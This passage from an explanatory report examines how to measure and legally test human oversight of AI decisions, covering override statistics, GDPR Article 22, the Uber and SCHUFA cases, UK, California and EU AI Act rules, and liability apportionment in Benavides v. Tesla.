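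They also tested whether the measure can predict which AI will help people most. In an experiment with 421 participants who estimated house prices, two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the participants could not interpret, so it had more to add to their judgement. That AI reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. This difference is in the expected direction but very small. It grew to 1.6 points (6.9 against 5.3) when participants also saw which features gave the AI information they lacked.

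### How many overrides are enough

Overseers often override too rarely for anyone to judge them individually. Suppose an overseer makes six overrides in a month and four are correct. Her success rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. We can be fairly sure that she isn't choosing at random like Ben, whose overrides are correct only 15% of the time, but we can't tell whether she improves on the AI, which would require a success rate above 50%.

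The interval narrows slowly as the record grows:

| Correct overrides | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 67% | 22% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The agency would typically need between 10 and 20 overrides from someone as good as Cara before it could conclude that she does more good than harm. If selective labels hide half of the outcomes, it would need twice as many.

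ExpertTest has the same limitation. When Alur and colleagues used 100 pairs of patients, a swap would have mattered in only six. The doctors had admitted the right patient in five of these, but the p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence became convincing only with more pairs.

An agency can also run a direct trial, in which it lets the AI decide some randomly chosen claims alone and sends the rest to an overseer, but this requires far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as Cara's, from 85% to 91% correct, the trial would need about 460 claims in each group. Detecting an improvement of one percentage point would take more than 19,000 in each. A trial with no significant difference between the groups may therefore have been too small to detect a real improvement.

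Even the large dataset of Angelova and colleagues contains only about 600 cases per judge. For a typical judge, chance alone could easily move the misconduct rate by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average effect of 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm because they combined the evidence from all 62, but they warn that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably how well each one performs. An agency could likewise learn that one in ten of its overseers improves on the AI without being able to identify them.

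## Legal tests of whether human involvement was real

Data protection law gives people extra protection against decisions that a machine made without real human involvement. It doesn't require anyone to measure how much an overseer contributed. A court or regulator only has to decide whether the involvement was real, and may have to do so from a single person's case, without the hundreds of decisions that a statistical comparison needs.

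To see how the rules treat two reviewers who look alike, suppose that Ann approves every recommendation without reading the file, while Dan reviews each one carefully. Both handle the month in which the AI makes no errors, so each log contains 1,000 recommendations and 1,000 approvals. Ann also leaves each file open for as long as Dan takes to read it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them, such as refusing them a benefit, or that affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In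 *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory human check would satisfy the wording of Article 22. On a literal reading, Ann's signature would take all 1,000 decisions outside the article. European regulators have rejected that reading. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the guidelines that national data protection authorities adopted together in 2017 and revised in 2018. They require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count.

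Ann has the authority to change decisions and is competent enough to get 80% of claims right without the AI, but she considers no data. Her decisions are therefore solely automated, unlike Dan's. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is difficult for the agency because its log is consistent with both Ann's way of working and Dan's.

### The Uber cases

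The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this problem of proof in April 2023, when it decided several related cases that drivers had brought against ride-hailing companies. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted in 2021 that the decisions were not fully automated. The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and they had not spoken to the drivers.

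Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers did more than rubber-stamp decisions. The court did not need to find that they had rubber-stamped them. Dan's agency could lose in the same way if its only evidence is a log of approvals, even though he read every file.

The Dutch data protection authority later investigated a longer period, from 2018 to 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority imposed the fine in August 2026. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver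 deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice but appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A policy is weak evidence about any particular driver, because it doesn't show that anyone reviewed his case, or did so before he lost his account.

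The authority's draft guidance on human involvement, from March 2025, goes further than the 2017 guidelines. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that reviewers need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case warrants it. Ann would fail this condition in a month with 150 wrong recommendations. In Dan's month no case warrants an override, so Ann's record gives no sign that she would fail it.

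### Scores that determine someone else's decision

The Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, widely known as the SCHUFA ruling, concerns an organisation that produces a score and leaves the final decision to somebody else. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

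The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the calculation did not count as a decision, neither company would owe the applicant a useful explanation, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling means that a credit agency whose scores are used this way may produce them only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

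The German court that referred the case found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" to consumers whose scores were too low, and this finding was the evidence of strong reliance. The judgment gives no percentage, and the Court did not have to consider a lender whose staff study each application and usually agree with the score.

Dan is in that position if an outside company runs the benefits agency's AI. The agency denies all 500 claims that the company recommends denying, whether Ann or Dan signs the denials. Ann draws only on the recommendations. Dan would have denied the same 500 claims without seeing them, so it is doubtful that the recommendations determine his decisions. A regulator who looked only at how often denials follow recommendations would conclude that the AI decides in both cases.

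A high rate of agreement with an algorithm's recommendations is weak evidence of strong reliance on them, because the reviewer might have made the same decisions without them. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the algorithm even without seeing its recommendation. The agency could test reliance as the Dane County experiment did, by hiding the recommendation for a random half of the claims.

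Even as a measure of agreement, the German court's finding differs from an override rate, because it concerns only unfavourable scores. Cara leaves 450 of the AI's 500 recommended denials in place, and it is unclear whether 90% is "almost all". An overseer who instead reversed 100 recommended payments and no denials would have the same 10% override rate as Cara, but every recommended denial would stand, so the AI's output would be final for the people Article 22 chiefly protects.

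### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a copy of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and has since replaced Article 22 of its version with Articles 22A to 22D. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026, for decisions from that date on. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

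The definition puts into law what EU regulators had to read into the word "solely", but failing the test usually has milder consequences in the UK. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as information about health. A disability benefit claim will normally contain such data, so if Ann handles it, the agency needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a legal or contractual basis.

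A claimant who asks for human intervention might get another overseer who works the way Ann does. Whether the human involvement was real is then also a question at the review stage, so an agency can't avoid it by treating every decision as automated and relying on the safeguards.

The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed an interpretation in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

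- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In the system that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin studied, for example, the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. The unflagged cases would count as solely automated, however carefully the human reviews the others.

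The ICO also excludes people whose only influence comes before the system produces its result, such as those who design it or merely enter data for it to process. Staff at the Polish job centres who chose the answers that a program then scored could have had considerable influence on someone's profile, more than Ann has on any claim. But if they did nothing further, the profile would count as solely automated under the ICO's criteria.

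In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager counts as involved despite agreeing with the system, so Dan should too. Ann has authority, but she doesn't review the decision or consider the data. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the human was involved, but approving 1,000 claims without comment would leave a poor record of Dan's work.

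Many organisations may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Keystone Law's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI, recruitment*, 2026). Employers often described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but an employer's own description of a tool is evidently not reliable evidence of human involvement.

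The ICO published the guidance as a draft for consultation, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November 2026. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance.

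### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

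Unlike the UK Act, the California regulations define human involvement themselves. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits agency. If Ann and Dan worked for a California lender instead, Ann would not meet the definition of human involvement because she analyses nothing. The lender would therefore owe applicants a notice about the technology, access to information about how it works and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Dan would meet the definition. The definition also requires knowing how to use the output, so an overseer who reads each file diligently but misunderstands the AI's risk score could fail to meet it.

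The California definition does not require the reviewer to ever disagree with the AI or improve on its decisions. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, but they saw the defendants' records and had the power to release or detain. A private decision-maker with similar habits could satisfy the definition and still make the results worse.

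### The capacity to oversee under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act differs in that its duties apply whether or not the final decision counts as automated. Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reproduce in full, requires the company that develops a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

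Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisation must also keep any automatically generated system logs it controls for at least six months.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

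Both articles mainly concern what an overseer is able to do. If Ann has the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires, and the software gives her every option that Article 14 requires, the agency could have a good case that it complies even though nobody reads the claims. But Article 14 also states that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Ann's signature prevents none of them. It is uncertain how far that aim limits a provider or an employer, because the Act has no operational standard for effective oversight. Ann would probably pass an audit based on a checklist, though not one that tested her oversight by experiment.

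The same arrangement can therefore comply with one of the two EU laws and breach the other. Ann's agency, for example, might satisfy the AI Act on paper while breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. A well-trained switch who monitors the system and steps in only when something looks wrong could provide effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, but the decisions she never examines would probably still be solely automated under the GDPR. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 appears to require. If they are right, adding a mandatory signature to satisfy the GDPR could leave people less protected when the time for it is taken from monitoring.

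### Evidence that could satisfy the rules

The rules have a good deal in common, but they differ in the evidence an organisation would need:

| Evidence | EU guidelines on Article 22 | ICO's draft guidance | California's definition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To reverse an output or stop the system |
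| Competence | To change the decision | Understanding of the system's logic, limits and risks | Ability to interpret and use the output | Training, and understanding of the system's limits |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but review must come before the decision takes effect | No minimum | No minimum, but overseers need adequate support |
| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret the output |
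| Records | Organisation must be able to prove compliance | How the human was involved | Not part of the definition | System logs |

None of these rules requires a record of changed decisions, but such a record is useful evidence of authority because an override that took effect proves that the agency allows overrides. Dan has no overrides, but the agency could point to Cara's if she works under the same rules. Her overrides are evidence only of authority to change decisions in the direction she changed them. For example, Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén risk level but can't lower it, so even a long record of increases wouldn't show that they had authority to lower it.

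Very short review times, like those reported at Cigna, can refute a claim that a reviewer was involved, but long ones can't prove it. Ann's review times match Dan's, so a manager who measured only time and overrides couldn't tell which of them satisfied the law.

A planted-error test would give much better evidence. If Dan rejects all 20 planted errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that he catches more than 86% of errors of that kind. That would be evidence that he is competent, and it would make it very likely that he reads the files. Hiding the recommendations would also let us tell him apart from Ann, but she would make more wrong decisions.

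These tests measure an overseer's general habits, but data protection law protects each person separately. If Dan were tired one afternoon and signed ten claims unread, his test results would hardly change, but those ten claimants would have had no meaningful human involvement. To cover individual cases, the agency could have overseers write a short reason for each decision that mentions something in the file that isn't in the AI's output. Ann would then have to open the file, though she could avoid this by letting another AI system write the reasons for her.

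The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) score is a poor test of past involvement, because Ann and Dan both get 0. It is more useful before an organisation starts using a system. Douer and Meyer describe an operator in a closed room who authorises firing whenever a light goes on. She has authority but no information of her own. A score of 0 at the design stage would show the organisation that its overseer would have nothing to consider except the output, and so could not meet the EU guidelines however diligent she was.

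ExpertTest and the measures of added information could show that an overseer used knowledge beyond the AI's recommendation. They would work for Cara, but they require knowing the correct answers. They also can't show Dan's involvement in a month when the AI makes no errors, so an agency that relied on them would have no proof of it until the AI began to fail.

Other methods do not measure what these rules require. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a signature that was necessary for a denial has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether it was Ann's or Dan's, but regulators have rejected this kind of formal involvement as insufficient. A Shapley value divides a result into shares, but no rule makes involvement depend on a share. Liability for the harm caused by a wrong decision is a separate legal question.

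### The lack of numerical thresholds

None of the rules in this section sets a minimum override rate, review time, hit rate or share of the decision. A regulator might want a threshold because organisations would know in advance whether they complied. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and a clear threshold might reduce that inconsistency.

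But a regulator who relied on the easiest numbers to collect would reach the wrong conclusions, for the same reasons that those numbers make poor targets for an employer. Ben would meet a minimum override rate and Dan would not, while both Dan and Ann would meet a minimum review time. A minimum hit rate on planted errors would separate them correctly, but the result would depend on how difficult the errors were. The regulator would have to standardise the test separately for benefit claims, job applications and loans, and set a maximum false-alarm rate to exclude people who reject everything.

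The UK government could attempt this without a new Act, because Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act does contain one number, in Article 14. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, the organisation may not act on the result until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The Act makes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. An auditor could easily confirm that two people had signed, but would still have to find out whether either had looked at the image.

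## How courts divide liability between the overseer and the maker

When a wrong decision harms someone, a court may have to decide how much of the compensation each party should pay, which lawyers call apportionment. The result is usually a set of percentages, such as 60% for an overseer and 40% for the company that made the AI. A judge or jury sets these by weighing the parties' conduct, without a formula, although they look like the shares from a Shapley calculation. A party with no legal liability gets no percentage, however much it affected the outcome.

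### Parties and grounds of liability

Suppose Ann signs a recommended denial of a valid claim without reading the file, and the claimant loses $100,000 as a result. Suppose also that a court lets the claimant sue for this loss. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims against public bodies and claims for purely financial loss, so a real claimant might only be able to appeal for the benefit itself.

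Only people and organisations can be parties to a case, so a court can't assign a percentage of liability to an AI system, which has no legal personality and no money. The earlier blame tables gave the AI its own share, but a court would have to attribute that share to somebody, such as the developer or the agency that chose the system. If nobody is legally answerable for the AI's error, the other parties take on its share or the claimant bears the loss.

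The claimant then needs a ground of liability against each party. Ann is liable in negligence if she breached a duty to read the file and a proper review would have prevented the denial. The developer is liable in negligence if it was careless. Under strict product liability, it can also be liable for a defective product even if it took care. Whether an AI that is wrong in 15% of cases is defective depends on what its users were entitled to expect and whether a safer design was feasible.

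This step removes some people who score highly under the causal definitions. The careful overseer who relied on an employer's mistaken letter scored 1, the same as Ann, but she breached no duty, so a court would assign her no liability.

An employer is normally liable for what its employees do wrong in the course of their work, so the agency would pay Ann's share. In theory, it could reclaim the money from her. The House of Lords allowed such a claim against a careless lorry driver in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. The agency may also be at fault itself, for example if it gave Ann too little time to read 1,000 files. Employer liability seldom protects a self-employed reviewer or someone driving their own car.

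### Setting the percentages

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) sets out the usual American approach. It comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law many US courts follow. If different parties caused separable parts of the damage, each is responsible for its own part, as when one crash breaks a woman's leg and another breaks her arm. Nobody can split a single wrongful denial this way, so the court assigns percentages using two factors:

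- the nature of each person's risky conduct, including how far they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm;
- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

For the first factor, the commentary mentions how unreasonable the conduct was and what the person was able to do. Ann read nothing even though she knew that the AI made mistakes, which counts against her, but an impossible workload would count in her favour. For the second factor, the commentary mentions how remote the conduct was from the harm, when it occurred, and how the risk it created compares with the harm that followed. A court that gives timing much weight may assign more liability to overseers, since they usually act last.

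The Restatement refers to percentages of "responsibility" because some parties may not have been at fault. A jury may have to compare a careless overseer with a developer that is liable only because its product was defective.

In the United Kingdom, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 covers cases in which several people are liable for the same damage. One of them can recover from another whatever amount the court finds "just and equitable", given the other's responsibility for the damage. Courts consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. They can set the amount anywhere from nothing to a full indemnity.

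The UK Supreme Court explained in *Jackson v Murray* (2015) why courts can't divide responsibility precisely. A 13-year-old girl had stepped out from behind her school minibus into the path of a car that was going too fast. The trial judge held the driver 10% responsible, the first appeal court 30%, and the Supreme Court 50%, by three votes to two. Lord Reed called apportionment "a somewhat rough and ready exercise" and said there can be several legitimate answers. Nobody can measure the relevant factors exactly, and the two faults were different in kind, because the driver had endangered someone else while the girl had neglected her own safety.

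This second difficulty is less serious when both parties endangered a third person, as Ann and a careless developer would have done, but the first remains. The courts in *Jackson* largely agreed about what had happened on the road, yet the driver's share varied by 40 percentage points.

### Who pays if one party cannot

Suppose the court holds Ann 60% responsible and the developer 40%, but the developer has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole amount from either party. A party that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the other through a contribution claim.

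| Rule | Both can pay | The developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | The agency pays $60,000 and the developer $40,000 | The agency pays $60,000, and the claimant loses $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The claimant can collect $100,000 from either, and a contribution claim restores the 60–40 split | The agency pays $100,000 |

The agency's bill can rise by two thirds even though the percentages stay the same. British law generally makes each person who causes the same damage liable for all of it. American states' rules vary so much that the Restatement sets out five alternative systems, some of which depend on a party's percentage or on the type of damage.

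The claimant may also be partly responsible, for instance because she left out a document the agency had asked for. Under comparative fault, a court reduces her compensation by her percentage of responsibility. If she was 20% responsible for a $100,000 loss, she can recover at most $80,000. In its pure form, this rule lets a claimant who was 90% responsible recover the other 10%. Most American states use a modified form that gives her nothing once her share reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds it.

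### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal court in Miami applied these steps to a driver and his partly automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran a stop sign and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

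Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to intervene. McGee was acting as a switch, because the car continued unless he did something. He was also doing some of the driving. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) points out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the system had still detected the stop sign and the parked car.

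The injured parties sued Tesla on the ground that the car was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that they said it should have had:

- geofencing, which would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

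They also said that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. The Chamber, a business lobby, supported Tesla in an amicus brief, which is an argument to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. Its brief is therefore better evidence of what the parties disputed than of who was right.

Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unsafe. The jury had to judge the car by the technology of its time, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the plaintiffs also criticised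 the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the system could do more than it could.

### The dispute over causation

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. McGee had admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. But this admission shows only that his inattention was a but-for cause, and a harm can have several such causes. Tesla could avoid liability on this ground only if the crash would have happened even with a safer design.

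The answer depends on how McGee would have behaved in a different car. If geofencing had kept Autopilot off on that road, he might have left his phone on the floor until he could stop. Or he might have reached for it anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do. A camera would have prevented the crash only if its warning had made him look up in time. Tesla said that the opposing experts had only speculated about this. The jury disagreed, and Insurance Journal reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, later held that the evidence "more than supports" its verdict.

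As with the causal definitions, nobody can rerun the human's part of the event, so a court decides by asking whether the evidence makes one answer more likely than not.

### From $129 million to $42.6 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which $59 million was for the parents of Benavides Leon and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), an American law firm. Tesla cites the individual amounts from the court's judgment:

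| Claimant | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| One parent | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| The other parent | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67% comes to $86.43 million, but Reuters (2025) reports that he won't pay it because he was not a defendant. According to Marquette University Law School, he had already settled a separate case with the same claimants. Florida lets a jury assign a percentage of fault to someone outside the trial, which keeps a defendant from paying for that person's conduct. The state also abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006. If that rule had still applied, Tesla might have owed the full $129 million, minus whatever McGee had paid. It might not have recovered any of the difference from him, because settling often protects a person from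 contribution claims.

If McGee himself had sued Tesla for an injury, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If juries assigned Tesla a third of the fault for those deaths, the company would still often owe nothing. Makers therefore have a stronger financial reason to protect bystanders from an inattentive overseer than to protect the overseer.

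It is unclear what the 67% measures, because the jury did not explain how it weighed McGee's carelessness, the car's design and the causal role of each. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that filed an amicus brief for Tesla, the case went to trial only on strict liability, and the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The jurors had to compare a person's recklessness with a product's defects. An engineer could not use the figure to predict how often drivers correct Autopilot or what the next jury would decide.

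### Punitive damages and the appeal

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The court did not reduce them by McGee's percentage, since the punishment was for Tesla alone. With the $42.57 million in compensation, Tesla's total is about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

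McGee's share may still affect the punitive damages. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages "awarded" to each claimant, and the parties disagree about whether that means the full $129 million or only Tesla's share. The punitive award is within the limit if the full amount counts, since the limit would be $387 million, but if only Tesla's share counts, the limit would be $127.71 million and the court would have to cut the award by about $72 million. The trial court used the full amount, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

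Tesla and the Chamber argue that basing the punitive limit on the full loss could lead to absurd results. A defendant who was only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. That is a good objection, but basing the limit on the defendant's share has an odd consequence too, because the limit then depends on how badly someone else behaved. If McGee had been 90% responsible, the limit would have fallen to $38.7 million, even though Tesla had designed and sold the same car.

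Tesla also relies on the US Constitution. The Supreme Court has said that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages of the same amount may be the most that due process allows. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, but only about 1.6 times the full loss.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, as case No. 26-10858. The appeal was still at the briefing stage in July 2026 and appears to be undecided. If the court leaves the compensation as it is, the dispute over punitive damages could end in several ways:

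| Decision on appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share is the limit | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Tesla's share itself is the limit | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

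The court could also order a new trial, find Tesla not liable, or reduce the compensation. In its request to the trial court, Tesla argued that the losses were worth at most $69 million, which would make its share about $23 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation contends that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a third party bears most of the responsibility. It also relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. *Banner* could matter a great deal because federal courts usually follow state appeals courts on state law. The argument from McGee's larger share is logically weaker. Tesla's 33% share means that the jury thought it less responsible than McGee, but doesn't establish how bad its conduct was, since both could have behaved very badly even if McGee behaved worse.

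### The rule in the European Union

The EU has a different rule for people harmed by defective products. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The maker can try to recover some of the money from the third party under national law. This rule was already in the EU's 1985 directive, and Article 13 of the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, keeps it for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The main change for AI is that the new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

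If a similar crash happened in Europe and a court found the car defective, the driver would count as a third party in the victims' claim against the maker, so the maker would owe them full compensation whether the driver was 10% or 67% responsible. His percentage would matter only in a later claim between him and the maker. But if the driver sued for his own injuries, the court could reduce his compensation because of his fault, possibly to nothing.

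Under the same rule, if a patient was harmed because a defective AI system missed a tumour and a doctor approved its report too quickly, the maker couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor. It might still cite the doctor's role to argue that the product was not defective, on the ground that a system sold to assist specialists need not be as reliable as one that works alone. A hospital could answer that hasty approvals are so common that makers should foresee them.

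The directive would rarely help the claimant whose benefit Ann refused. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the claimant would need another legal ground unless the refusal had made her ill.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

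Even that directive would have done little for people harmed by a decision that an overseer had signed. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then assessed the matter and acted. The Commission reasoned that tracing such damage to a human act is no harder than it would be without AI. Anybody can find Ann's signature in the log, but it is much harder to establish whether she assessed anything and whether a proper assessment would have changed the result. An agency could have kept its decisions outside the directive by having an overseer sign them without assessing them.

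### Shapley values in tort

Some economists think courts could set percentages more consistently. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) treats the division of damages as a cooperative game whose players are the wrongdoers. The value of each group of wrongdoers is the damage its members would have caused without the others. The Shapley value divides the total damage among the wrongdoers.

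They also consider successive wrongs, in which the first makes the second possible. Suppose a driver causes an injury that costs $60,000, and a careless doctor makes it worse, adding $40,000. The driver alone would have caused $60,000 of damage, and the doctor alone would have caused none, because there would have been no patient. Together they caused $100,000. The driver's Shapley value is $80,000 and the doctor's is $20,000, so the driver pays for the original injury and the two split the additional damage equally.

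In Ann's case, we can treat her failure to read and the developer's faulty design as the two wrongs. If a careful review would certainly have caught the error, neither wrong alone would have caused a loss, and each party owes $50,000. If a careful review would have had a 40% chance of missing the error, the faulty design alone would have caused an expected loss of $40,000, so the developer owes $70,000 and Ann owes $30,000. This method has an advantage over the rules of Qi, Schölkopf and Jin because the shares depend on how likely a careful review was to catch the error.

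In *Benavides*, the Shapley value depends on whether McGee would also have crashed in a safer car. If the crash required both his distraction and the car's defects, each side's share is 50%. If he would have crashed in a safer car, his share is 100%. The verdict assigned him 67%, which would be correct under this formula if there had been a 34% chance of the same crash in a safer car. He would then bear all of that 34% and half of the remaining 66%.

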